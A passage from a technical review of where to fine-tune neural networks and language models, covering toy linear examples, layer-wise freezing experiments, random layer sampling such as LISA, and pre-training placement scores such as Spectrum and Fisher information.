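where B is the first layer, v the last, and φ a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose each input x arrives as Ax, for some invertible matrix A. Replacing B with $BA^{-1}$ restores the old outputs exactly, while a new v may not be able to, because the frozen first layer may already have discarded information that v needs. Now suppose instead that every label is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv solves the problem, but changing B may not. For instance, if every number in v is positive, the network can't produce a negative output whatever B is.

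This explains why the wrong layer can fail, but training both layers can also express either solution. To show why training everything might do worse, Lee, Chen and colleagues used a network without φ and a very small target dataset. A single hidden unit is enough to see the idea. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2), \qquad v=1,\; b_1=1,\; b_2=0$$

so that the network outputs $x_1$. In the source data $x_2$ was always zero. The target function is $x_1 + 2x_2$, and the only training example is the input (0, 1) with the answer 2.

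If v is frozen, training raises $b_2$ to 2 and leaves $b_1$ unchanged, because the example has $x_1 = 0$ and so gives $b_1$ no gradient. The network now computes the target function exactly. If v can change too, gradient descent with very small steps ends at about v = 1.6 and $b_2$ = 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network fits the example perfectly, but it now computes $1.6x_1 + 2x_2$. The coefficient on $x_1$ was correct before training and is now wrong, which doesn't affect the training loss because $x_1 = 0$ in the example.

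The proof constructs larger cases in which, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, training the first layer reaches zero error and training both layers never does. It relies on data being scarce. One more example with $x_1 > 0$ would have exposed the mistake in the small network above. In the CIFAR-C experiments, the gap between training the first block and training everything also shrank as the target dataset grew. Freezing helped here mainly because it protected parts that were already correct.

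In another experiment, Lee, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained network, then tried to repair the damage by training each part in turn. Because they knew which part was damaged, the experiment is unusually informative about location. The table gives the accuracies after training, in percent.

| Part trained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
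|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

When one of the three blocks was damaged, training that block worked far better than training any other single part. But when the last layer was damaged, training block 3 worked just as well as training the last layer itself, so an experimenter who went by the highest score would have located the fault in the wrong place. Even in a small network with a known, local fault, how well training a part works is only a fairly good guide to where the fault is.

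In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained one region of each model at a time and measured how far its weights moved, relative to their original size. In all five, changes in the appearance of the scene moved the vision encoder most, and reworded instructions moved the language backbone most.

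Training only one region worked less well when appearance, layout, objects and wording all changed at once. Syed and colleagues tested this in the largest model, comparing two methods that each trained about 16 million parameters. Training only the region with the greatest movement gave 56.1% success, while LoRA spread evenly over the model gave 62.4%.

These robot models also have separate parts for processing images, processing text and producing actions, so when the images change, the vision part is the obvious one to adapt. The layers of a language model all have much the same form and share one residual stream, so it is less clear that a change of task should require changes at a particular depth.

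### Fixed blocks of layers in language models

In several recent studies of language models, the last layers were the worst ones to train alone. *DiaBlo* (2025) introduced a method that trains only square blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix, and applied it to eight layers of Llama-3-8B at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K was 60.7% when training the first eight layers, 58.9% for the second eight, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last. The groups are equal in size, so parameter count can't explain the differences.

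*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction for a different kind of training, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce answers that people prefer. Training the bottom layers helped substantially, and training the top layers only a little.

But the early layers are not always a good choice. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that, with LoRA on OLMo 2 models, the bottom fifth of the layers was among the worst places to train for GSM8K and the middle was the best. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about early layers on the same test. They differ in model, adapter and probably training data, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

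Training only the final layers does seem to suit some tasks. *LinguaMap* (2026) trained multilingual models to answer in the language of the question. The best setting was to train the last layer alone for Bloom-7.1B and the last two for Qwen-3-32B. However, the search varied only the number of final layers trained, so, like the work on BERT, it did not test earlier layers on their own.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, continued the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text and tested it on C-Eval, a set of four-choice Chinese exam questions. Training the first half of the layers gave 29.4% accuracy, training all of them 26.6%, and training the second half 25.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the best score was only slightly above chance and the other two were barely above it.

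Wu and colleagues traced the probability of the model's final answer through the layers and found that it changed most in the deep ones. They concluded that the deep layers carry out the task and that training should leave them alone, so they froze the second half of the layers.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from a similar analysis. They divided a model's layers into three stages, which interpret the text, reason, and put the result into words. Then they looked for the stage that most limits performance on a task and trained that one. They expect this stage to vary with both the task and the model.

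Both policies sound reasonable, since a part that does the work might be the one to improve or the one to protect.

### Five kinds of learning in the same model

Comparisons across papers can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the model and training method. The invented words that Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B were one of five kinds of material in an experiment that avoids this problem by keeping the model and training method the same:

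- Lexical binding is the task with invented words, such as "daxel" for a bird.
- Factual association adds an invented fact, such as the capital of a fictional country.
- Behavioural policy is a rule about when to act, such as asking for a recipient if a request to write an email doesn't name one.
- Causal mapping links an event to an effect, such as opening a valve to a fall in temperature.
- Procedural reasoning involves judging whether someone has completed all the steps of a procedure in order.

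The researchers wrote 25 items for each kind of learning, such as 25 invented words. They placed rank-8 adapters on all 32 layers or on an early, middle or late block of eight layers, and ran every condition with three random seeds. The three blocks cover only 24 layers, so the other eight had adapters only in the all-layer condition.

They scored each model in three ways. Acquisition is the average accuracy on direct questions and their paraphrases. Transfer is accuracy on questions that use the item in a new way. Boundedness is accuracy on similar-looking questions where the new knowledge should not apply, such as whether a daxel is a chair. The table shows average scores in percent, with the best of the three partial sites in bold.

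| Kind of learning | Measure | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical binding | Acquisition | 99.7 | **97.2** | 86.4 | 76.3 |
| | Transfer | 84.9 | 40.6 | 50.7 | **55.0** |
| | Boundedness | 39.7 | **68.0** | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Factual association | Acquisition | 89.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 | **52.1** |
| | Transfer | 82.0 | 20.4 | 35.3 | **63.1** |
| | Boundedness | 33.3 | 37.6 | 46.9 | **57.1** |
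| Behavioural policy | Acquisition | 94.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | **93.1** |
| | Transfer | 94.2 | 88.2 | **90.4** | 87.6 |
| | Boundedness | 89.6 | 73.1 | **85.8** | 64.2 |
| Causal mapping | Acquisition | 100.0 | 93.5 | **98.5** | 96.3 |
| | Transfer | 80.2 | 55.1 | **68.0** | 58.7 |
| | Boundedness | 50.0 | 28.4 | **50.0** | 44.7 |
| Procedural reasoning | Acquisition | 82.7 | 74.9 | **75.6** | 60.0 |
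| | Transfer | 68.7 | 33.8 | **62.4** | 58.7 |
| | Boundedness | 75.1 | 44.0 | 76.4 | **82.0** |

The best depth to train depends on what the model is learning. Of the partial sites, early layers were the best for learning new words and the worst for learning new facts, even though memorising a word's meaning seems similar to memorising a country's capital. The best site also depends on the measure, and for three of the five kinds of learning, no single site is best on all three scores. For example, training the early layers works best when invented words are tested only with direct questions, but when they are tested in new contexts, training the late layers works better and training everything works better still.

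A model can score well on boundedness without learning anything. Before any training, Llama got 100% on the boundedness questions for invented words, because it had learned nothing about those words that it could misapply. Excessive caution can also raise the score. After late-layer training on procedures, Llama wrongly labeled 21.1% of reworded complete procedures as incomplete, and Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that this caution partly explains the high late-layer score of 82.0%.

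### Matching the parameters and changing the model

In the main experiment, adapters on all layers have four times as many parameters as adapters on eight layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two sets of controls to remove this difference. In one, they raised the rank of the eight-layer adapters to 32. In the other, they kept the eight-layer adapters at rank 8 and lowered the all-layer adapters to rank 2.

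For facts, late layers still beat early ones on acquisition, by 50.1% to 35.3% at rank 32 and by 50.9% to 35.2% at rank 8. No block of eight layers was close to sufficient, but adapters on all layers reached 87.2% even at rank 2, with no more parameters than the late-layer adapters had. The number of trainable layers therefore mattered much more for these facts than the number of parameters.

All-layer training's large advantage in using new words was less stable. With the rank reduced to 2, all-layer training scored 52.9% on transfer, below early-layer training's 64.2%. The 64.2% is also odd, because those runs appear to have the same rank and layers as the ones that averaged 40.6% in the main experiment. Early-layer boundedness on procedures likewise fell from 44.0% to 11.1% with no apparent change in settings. Three seeds are evidently too few to measure some of these differences.

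The choice of training set size may also have favoured all-layer training. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the number of examples per item by finding where all-layer training came close to its best acquisition and transfer, which was ten examples for invented words. In a preliminary single run with 12 examples, all-layer training scored only 50.0% on transfer. Its 44.3-point lead over early-layer training on transfer therefore comes from a training set size at which it did particularly well.

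They then repeated the main experiment with Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Three of the patterns from Llama appeared in all five models. Late layers beat early ones at transferring facts, by 7.8 to 63.3 points. Middle layers beat late ones at withholding a behavioural policy where it didn't apply. Middle layers also beat early ones at transferring procedures, though by only 1.3 points in Gemma.

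The early-layer advantage for acquiring words appeared in four of the five models, but in Qwen late layers won by 47.7 points. The middle-layer advantage for causal transfer also appeared in four models, with a tie in Gemma. Gemma had learned the causal material poorly even with all layers trained, and did much better when given more examples, so its result may be weak evidence about depth.

To compare the influence of task and model, Ramnauth and Scassellati calculated, for every measure, the difference between training each partial site and training all layers. The kind of learning explained 25.0% of the variation in these differences, and the choice of model explained 34.2%. The remaining 40.8% combines random variation between seeds with any effects specific to one model on one task.

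The best depth for learning a fact or a procedure therefore depends partly on the model. The 34.2% may overstate how much the models differ internally, though, because all of them were trained with set sizes chosen for Llama. A model that needed more examples would have an unusual profile for that reason alone.

### Why they do not infer separate modules

Ramnauth and Scassellati reject the interpretation that early layers handle words, middle layers handle procedures and later layers handle facts, though these results could suggest it. Their main reason is that a transformer changes and reuses information at every depth, so the effect of training one block depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.

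Their own data support this caution. On acquisition of new facts, training only the late layers fell 37.5 points short of training all of them, which is evidence against a late module for new facts. For behavioural policies, every site reached at least 84% on acquisition, so learning the rule doesn't require any particular one of these blocks. The blocks are coarse and were trained only with LoRA, so a different division of the layers, or full fine-tuning of each block, might give different results.

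They also did not test whether any block is necessary. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran that test in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, using a model that reasons about images. They trained it with reinforcement learning while freezing the early, middle or late third of its layers, and concluded that changes to the middle and late layers are necessary for the improvement.

Their numbers don't support this very well. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on text-only reasoning from 26% to 34%, and freezing any third of the layers kept the whole gain. Accuracy reached 36% with the early third frozen, 38% with the middle third and 34% with the late third. A measure of whether the model reasons equally well from an image and from a description of it rose from 21% to 29% in ordinary training, and to 27% with the late layers frozen. The clearest loss was in visual perception, which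 fell from 33% to 25% when Li and colleagues froze the middle layers.

For reasoning, then, no third was necessary. The model could apparently learn what it needed in whichever layers remained free.

### When the measure decides which layers look best

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether models can describe their own learned preferences. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much the noise or price of a washing machine mattered, but the models saw only which option the character would choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models to state these preferences as numbers.

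This gives two scores. Decision performance is the correlation between the character's true preferences and the ones implied by the model's choices. Faithfulness is the correlation between those implied preferences and the ones the model states. The model received no training in stating preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues put adapters on the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B. With ten or more layers adapted, the model made good decisions, with a correlation of at least 0.75, and adapting further layers made little difference to its choices. But it described its preferences much more faithfully when the adapters stopped at layer 10, 15 or 20 than when they went further.

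The versions with more adapters could have learned the same solution, but evidently learned a different one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the layers that put information into words can use a preference only if it enters the residual stream early enough. Training on choices alone doesn't reward an early location, so a model with more adapters may store the preference too late. Freezing the later layers forces the model to store it earlier.

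They found a related change within a single training run of a 32-billion-parameter model that had adapters on every layer. Decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92 between an early checkpoint and a later one, while faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the first, which suggests that the learned preferences had moved towards the input. Both checkpoints had adapters on every layer, so knowing which layers could change would not have revealed this difference.

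Training different sets of layers can teach a model a new task equally well but cause different amounts of forgetting. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) divided the 28 layers of Qwen2-7B, the language part of a model that also handles images, into the first 23 and the last five. Training only the last five caused little forgetting, but the model also learned little. Freezing those five and training the first 23 taught the model about as much as training all 28, and avoided much of the forgetting. This doesn't show that early layers learn better, because the first group is much larger.

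In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) found a larger contrast by freezing weights by type instead of by depth. After Qwen3-1.7B learned 150 invented facts, its recall was about 99% whichever weights were trained, but the loss of its older abilities varied widely. Aguilar measured those abilities by the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which was 57.7% before training. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 26.3%, close to guessing. With attention frozen, it fell to 35.6%, and with about a third of the MLP weights, chosen by a score, also frozen, it fell only to 50.2%.

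These policies are interchangeable on recall, so recall alone gives no basis for choosing which weights to freeze. Aguilar used a high learning rate to stress older abilities, which probably exaggerates the differences in how well the policies preserved them. Even the best policies lost some of those abilities, because the weights still being trained kept changing the inputs to the frozen ones.

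## What does training randomly chosen layers show?

Engineers usually choose which layers to freeze before training starts, but they can also train a few randomly chosen layers and swap them for others every few steps. The best-known method of this kind is layerwise importance sampled AdamW (LISA), introduced by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024). The choice of layers doesn't depend on the task, so how well LISA works gives some idea of how much the choice matters.

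### The skew in LoRA's weight norms

Pan and colleagues began by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B both ways on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. After every step they recorded the size of each layer's weights, and then averaged over all T steps:

$$w^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\theta_t^{(\ell)}\right\|_2$$

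Pan and colleagues measured the norm of each layer, including the output head and the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. Under LoRA, the embedding or the head had a much larger norm than the layers in between, often by a factor of hundreds. Full fine-tuning produced no such marked skew. They concluded that the importance of each layer differs between the two methods.

The norm measures how large the weights are, not how far training moved them or how much the task depends on them. The comparison may also mix two kinds of quantity. Fine-tuning changes pretrained weights only slightly, so if the LoRA norms included the frozen weights, they would look much like the norms from full fine-tuning. They don't, so for the middle layers they presumably cover only the small adapters. Pan and colleagues put adapters on all linear layers, which normally leaves out the embedding, so the embedding's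 norm may be that of a whole frozen matrix. If so, part of the skew comes from comparing a full matrix with small adapters.

### From the skew to an algorithm

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for estimating a sum from a few of its terms. It draws the terms that contribute most more often than the rest, then gives each of those draws less weight to compensate. Pan and colleagues used the uneven drawing without the compensation, because they wanted to reproduce LoRA's uneven pattern while training whole weight matrices. They reasoned that a layer with a small norm under LoRA should be trainable less often, with probability

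$$p^{(\ell)} = \frac{\tilde{w}^{(\ell)}}{w^{(\ell)}}$$

where $\tilde{w}$ is the norm under LoRA and $w$ the norm under full fine-tuning.

The method they actually tested is simpler. The embedding and the output head are always trainable, and all the layers between them have the same chance of selection. Training runs as follows:

1. Freeze every layer, but leave the embedding and output head trainable.
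2. Pick γ layers at random and unfreeze them.
3. Train for K steps with the AdamW optimizer.
4. Return to the first step, and continue until training ends.

The skew's only effect is therefore that the embedding and head always train. The "importance sampling" chooses uniformly among the layers, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the best strategy.

The main benefit is lower memory use, because the optimizer needs working memory only for the weights currently being trained. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B used 59 GB, while LISA with two layers at a time used 23 GB, the same as LoRA at rank 128. Unlike LoRA, LISA does not limit the rank of the change to a matrix.

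### How often each layer trains

Suppose a model has 32 layers and LISA draws two per period. The chance that a given layer is active in a given period is 2/32, or 1/16. Over n periods,

$$\text{expected active periods} = \frac{n}{16}, \qquad \text{chance of never training} = \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^n$$

If new layers are chosen every ten steps, a run of 1,000 steps has 100 periods. Each layer is active in 6.25 of them on average and has about a 0.16% chance of never training, so almost every layer changes at some point.

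The runs in *LISA* were often much shorter. In one set of experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, training lasted 122 steps, with two of the 32 layers drawn at random every 13 steps, for a total of ten draws. Each layer was active for an average of 0.625 periods and had a 52% chance of never training. At most 20 layers could be trained in a run, and on average about 17 would have stayed frozen throughout.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent*, changed the random selection so that every layer is selected once before any is selected again. With two layers per period, this would cover all 32 layers in 16 periods, whereas independent draws would miss about 11. This change brought small gains in their fine-tuning tests, which suggests that coverage matters a little.

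### The 2024 results

Pan and colleagues relied most on MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions and uses a language model to grade the answers out of ten. The other scores here are percentages.

| Model | Test | Before training | LoRA | LISA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.85 | 4.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MT-Bench | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
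| LLaMA-2-7B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.9 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | MT-Bench | 5.19 | 6.10 | 6.72 | 6.25 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | GSM8K | 54.8 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | PubMedQA (medicine) | 83.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 90.8 |

LISA beat LoRA in every row and full fine-tuning in every row except GSM8K, where it trailed full fine-tuning by six points. Pan and colleagues suggest that training only a few layers at a time acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They also suspect that LISA is better for memorisation than for reasoning. On LLaMA-2-7B, for example, it led LoRA by 1.45 points on MT-Bench's humanities questions but trailed it by 0.6 on the reasoning questions.

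The comparison between LISA and LoRA doesn't match the number of trainable weights. Judging by the matrix sizes in LLaMA-2-7B, LISA with two layers trains about 670 million weights at any moment, including 260 million in the embedding and head, while rank-128 adapters on all the linear modules in the layers have about 320 million. LISA's advantage could therefore come from training more weights or from having no rank limit, even if the random choice of layers contributes nothing.

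### LISA in later comparisons

LISA has done less well in more recent comparisons. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *MISA*, and Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three older or smaller models in *GRASS*. The scores are average accuracies over several arithmetic or commonsense tests. Tian and colleagues' LoRA scores are for rank 256, the better of the two ranks they tried.

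| Study | Model | Tests | LoRA | LISA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Arithmetic | 71.9 | 70.7 | – |
| | | Commonsense | 82.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 81.3 | 81.1 | – |
| | | Commonsense | 88.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | TinyLlama | Arithmetic | 32.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| | | Commonsense | 37.6 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| | Gemma-2B | Arithmetic | 59.2 | 56.5 | 60.2 |
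| | | Commonsense | 66.3 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | Arithmetic | 59.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| | | Commonsense | 75.9 | 75.1 | 77.8 |

LISA beats LoRA in only three of the ten rows. It beats full fine-tuning in only one of eight, by a tenth of a point, but never falls more than four points behind it. LISA is weakest on arithmetic, which fits Pan and colleagues' suspicion about reasoning. Both studies introduced rivals to LISA, so their researchers had less reason to tune it carefully.

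LISA's memory advantage also depends on the model. On Llama-3-8B, LISA needed 56.3 GB and LoRA needed 35.7 GB. Liu and colleagues attribute LISA's extra memory use to training the embedding and output head, which are large because the model has a large vocabulary.

### Replacing chance with estimated importance

If some layers matter much more than others for a task, a method that finds them should clearly beat choosing layers uniformly at random. Yao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Layer-wise Importance Matters* with IST, which places an adapter on every layer but trains only a quarter of the layers at each step, favouring those with high importance scores.

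All the scores start at zero. Every ten steps, IST picks three random sets, each containing half of the layers. For each set, it measures the loss while reducing the adapters outside the set to a quarter of their normal strength. If set j gives a loss of $L_j$, every layer in that set has its score changed in proportion to

$$r_j = e^{-L_j} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{-L_k}$$

A layer's importance score rises if the model does well when that layer's adapter keeps its full strength. The score measures a form of causal importance, but for the adapter rather than the pretrained layer. An untrained LoRA adapter adds nothing, so weakening it cannot affect the loss. The scores may therefore partly reflect which layers happened to train early.

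*OwLore* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024) trains whole layers, as LISA does, but changes the probability of choosing each layer. Layers with more outlier weights are more likely to be chosen. A weight counts as an outlier if its size, multiplied by the norm of the input feature it acts on, is more than 13 times the average for its layer. Liu and colleagues' method, MISA, samples modules instead of layers. It favours modules with large gradients but gives every module some chance of being chosen.

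| Method | Model and tests | Uniform sampling | Estimated importance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST, 8 of 32 layers | LLaMA-7B, commonsense | 75.8 | 76.5 | 0.7 |
| IST, 4 of 32 layers | LLaMA-7B, commonsense | 67.1 | 73.7 | 6.6 |
| OwLore's probabilities | LLaMA-2-7B, commonsense | 62.3 | 63.2 | 1.0 |
| MISA | Llama-3-8B, commonsense | 85.9 | 86.6 | 0.7 |
| MISA | Llama-3-8B, arithmetic | 71.1 | 73.6 | 2.5 |

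In most rows, the estimate adds between 0.7 and 2.5 points. The exception is IST with only four layers, where random choice did much worse than adapters on all 32 layers, which scored 74.7. With eight layers, random choice beat adapters on all 32 by 1.1 points. Yao and colleagues point out that LISA can work with one or two layers because it trains all the weights in them, while an adapter has far fewer weights to train. The choice of layers apparently matters more when very few weights are trained.

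Even when an estimate of layer importance improves results, it may not have identified the layers that matter. Li and colleagues tried a crude alternative in which the probability of sampling a layer fell from the first layer to the last. It scored 62.8, achieving more than half of the gain from counting outliers. Two importance scores from earlier work did slightly worse than uniform sampling, at 62.2 and 62.0.

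Tian and colleagues' method, GRASS, also favours layers with large gradients, and updates its estimates of layer importance throughout training. On LLaMA-2-7B arithmetic it scored 59.6. When they kept the initial estimates for the whole run, the score fell to 56.6, the same as LISA's. With fixed estimates, Gemma-2B scored 2.5 points higher than with LISA, but TinyLlama scored 2.9 points lower. They conclude that a layer's importance changes during training. If so, a ranking of layers describes one stage of a run rather than a lasting property of the network.

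Results also conflict when the choice of layers stays fixed. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), training eight random layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked as well as training eight chosen based on their activations. But in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), a calibrated choice of 12 of 36 layers gave 25% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than a random choice.

### What follows about location

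LISA's success does not single out any layer. In a long run, nearly every layer trains at some point, so the improvement could come from any or all of them. In a short run, many layers never train, and the random seed determines which ones. Pan and colleagues repeated their LLaMA-2-7B experiment with three seeds and got MT-Bench scores of 4.94, 4.92 and 4.89, so which layers trained evidently made little difference to the average score.

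Another version, which kept the same randomly drawn layers for the whole run, is better evidence of where adaptation happens. Three such runs scored 4.62, 4.60 and 4.67, below the 4.94 from swapping layers but above LoRA's 4.45 and not far below the 4.75 from full fine-tuning. Each run drew two of 32 layers, so all three would probably miss any particular layer. If learning to follow instructions depended on training one special layer, most of these runs should have failed.

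However, all three runs also trained the embedding and output head, and Pan and colleagues report no score for training those two parts alone. Much of the improvement from 3.29 could have come from them, which would be a different explanation for why the choice of layers hardly mattered.

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the embedding and head is unnecessary. MISA freezes both during fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B, its uniform version, which doesn't use importance scores, got 71.1 on arithmetic and 85.9 on commonsense, against 70.7 and 85.9 for LISA. This isn't a clean test, because MISA samples modules while LISA samples whole layers. But LISA trains the embedding and head constantly because LoRA's weight norms are skewed toward them, and MISA did just as well without training either. A large norm under LoRA is therefore weak evidence that a part needs training. Whether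 large weight changes mark the layers that matter is a separate question.

These results don't mean that all sites are equally good to train. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of MISA that always trained the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring modules. Training the highest-scoring modules gave 71.2 on arithmetic and 86.0 on commonsense, no better than uniform sampling. Training the lowest-scoring modules gave only 69.6 and 82.1. They noticed that always choosing the highest scores left many modules untrained, which may explain why that version gained so little. A random draw usually mixes good sites with poor ones, so uniform sampling can work well even when some sites are clearly worse to train.

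## What do scores for choosing layers before training measure?

Random choice often works well, but an engineer who wants to train one fixed set of layers needs a way to pick it. Several methods calculate a placement score for each layer or module before training, then train only the highest-ranked ones. If a score reliably picked good layers or modules to train, the property it measures might explain why training them works well. But the main scores measure quite different properties, and one uses no task data.

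### Spectrum's signal-to-noise ratio

*Spectrum* (Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, 2024) scores each weight matrix by its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.5 makes inputs along one direction ten times longer and inputs along the other half as long.

Even a matrix of random numbers has some fairly large singular values, but theory predicts how large they get. If the entries of a large m × n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values fall below about

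$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n}\right)$$

This limit comes from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02, it is 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56. Larger singular values are unlikely to arise by chance, so Spectrum counts them as signal and the rest as noise. Its threshold ε is only a rough version of the limit, because Hartford and colleagues drop a factor that depends on the matrix's size and measure spread by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) to reduce the influence of extreme values.

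If $s_k$ are the singular values and $s_{\max}$ is the largest, the score is

$$\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{s_k>\varepsilon}s_k}{\sum_{s_k<\varepsilon}s_k}$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 6, 3, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold is 2. The signal is 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 and the noise is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, which gives a ratio of 8.3. Dividing by the largest value, 10, gives a score of 0.83. If the largest value were 20, the ratio would rise to 12.6 but the score would fall to 0.63. Dividing by the largest value therefore favours matrices with several large singular values over those with a single dominant value.

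By default, Spectrum trains the highest-scoring quarter of each kind of matrix and freezes the rest. In a model with 32 layers, it trains eight query matrices, eight key matrices and so on, and the query matrices may come from different layers than the key matrices. Hartford and colleagues tested Spectrum on Llama-3-8B with a general instruction dataset, training either the top quarter or the top half. They compared it with QLoRA, which trains adapters added to a compressed model.

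| Method | Peak memory per GPU, eight GPUs (GB) | Memory on a single GPU (GB) | Training time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.9 | Ran out | 1 h 43 min |
| Spectrum, top half | 20.5 | 34.7 | 1 h 27 min |
| QLoRA | 21.3 | 23.4 | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectrum, top quarter | 19.2 | 27.5 | 1 h 6 min |
| QLoRA on Spectrum's top quarter | 17.0 | 21.2 | 55 min |

Hartford and colleagues report that both versions of Spectrum matched or beat full fine-tuning on several benchmarks. They suggest that a small subset of layers contains what matters for this kind of training. However, they didn't compare these results with training a random quarter of the matrices or the lowest-scoring quarter. LISA often comes close to full fine-tuning with randomly chosen layers, so a good result from training a quarter of the matrices doesn't show that using the score to choose them selected the right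 quarter.

Spectrum's score also depends only on the pretrained weights, so a given model gets the same ranking whether the task is writing poetry or fixing code. A score that uses no task data can't measure task-relevant information, though Hartford and colleagues describe high-scoring layers as containing more of it. In experiments by Ramnauth and Scassellati, the best block of Llama-3.1-8B to train was an early one for new words and a late one for new facts, so no fixed ranking could have been right for both.

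At most, Spectrum could identify matrices that are good to train for many tasks. Part of its rationale applies across tasks. Hartford and colleagues argue that matrices with large singular values have the most effect on the model's internal vectors, and that freezing the others preserves scattered facts from pretraining. Their experiments don't separately test the second argument, which is about forgetting.

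### Fisher scores

The empirical Fisher score uses both the inputs and the answers of the new task. *Where to Adapt Matters* calculates it for each layer $\ell$ as

$$I_\ell=\frac{1}{N d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i\mid x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are one of N training inputs and its answer, and the $\theta_j$ are the layer's $d_\ell$ weights.

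As a measure of sensitivity, Fisher information has an exact meaning. If F is its value for one weight, changing that weight by a small amount δ shifts the model's output distribution by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F\delta^2$$

as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With δ = 0.01, a weight with F = 400 shifts the distribution by 0.02, and one with F = 4 by only 0.0002. Strictly, this holds when the answers used to calculate F come from the model itself. The empirical version uses the training answers instead, and the two can differ considerably if the model initially finds those answers unlikely.

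Squaring the gradients also removes their sign. Suppose two training examples give one weight gradients of 3 and −3, and another weight gradients of 3 and 3. Both weights have an average squared gradient of 9, but training on these examples would barely move the first weight because its gradients cancel. A layer can therefore have a high Fisher score even if its gradients mostly cancel across examples.

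Fisher scores are also hard to compare across kinds of matrix. *LAARA* (2026), a method that uses these scores to set each adapter's rank, finds that raw scores differ too much in scale between query, value and other matrices to be used directly. Averaging scores over a whole layer avoids this problem when layers have the same structure, but it hides differences within a layer.

In the 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models, Fisher scores are generally high in early layers, fall with depth and rise again in the last few. The pattern holds for both mathematics and programming, which suggests that the scores partly reflect depth rather than the task. In *AdaGradSelect*, Kumar, Gupta and Chawla (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by updating only the two of its 25 blocks with the largest gradients at each step. Most of the updates also went to the first few blocks, and performance on GSM8K came close to that of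 full fine-tuning.

### The input-output similarity proxy

Calculating gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory, so *Where to Adapt Matters* proposes a substitute that takes less. It calculates the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If the stream is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), and the similarity is 0.71. If the layer adds (1, 0) instead, the vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the similarity is 1. The method averages the similarity at the last token of 100 task inputs and doesn't require the correct answers.

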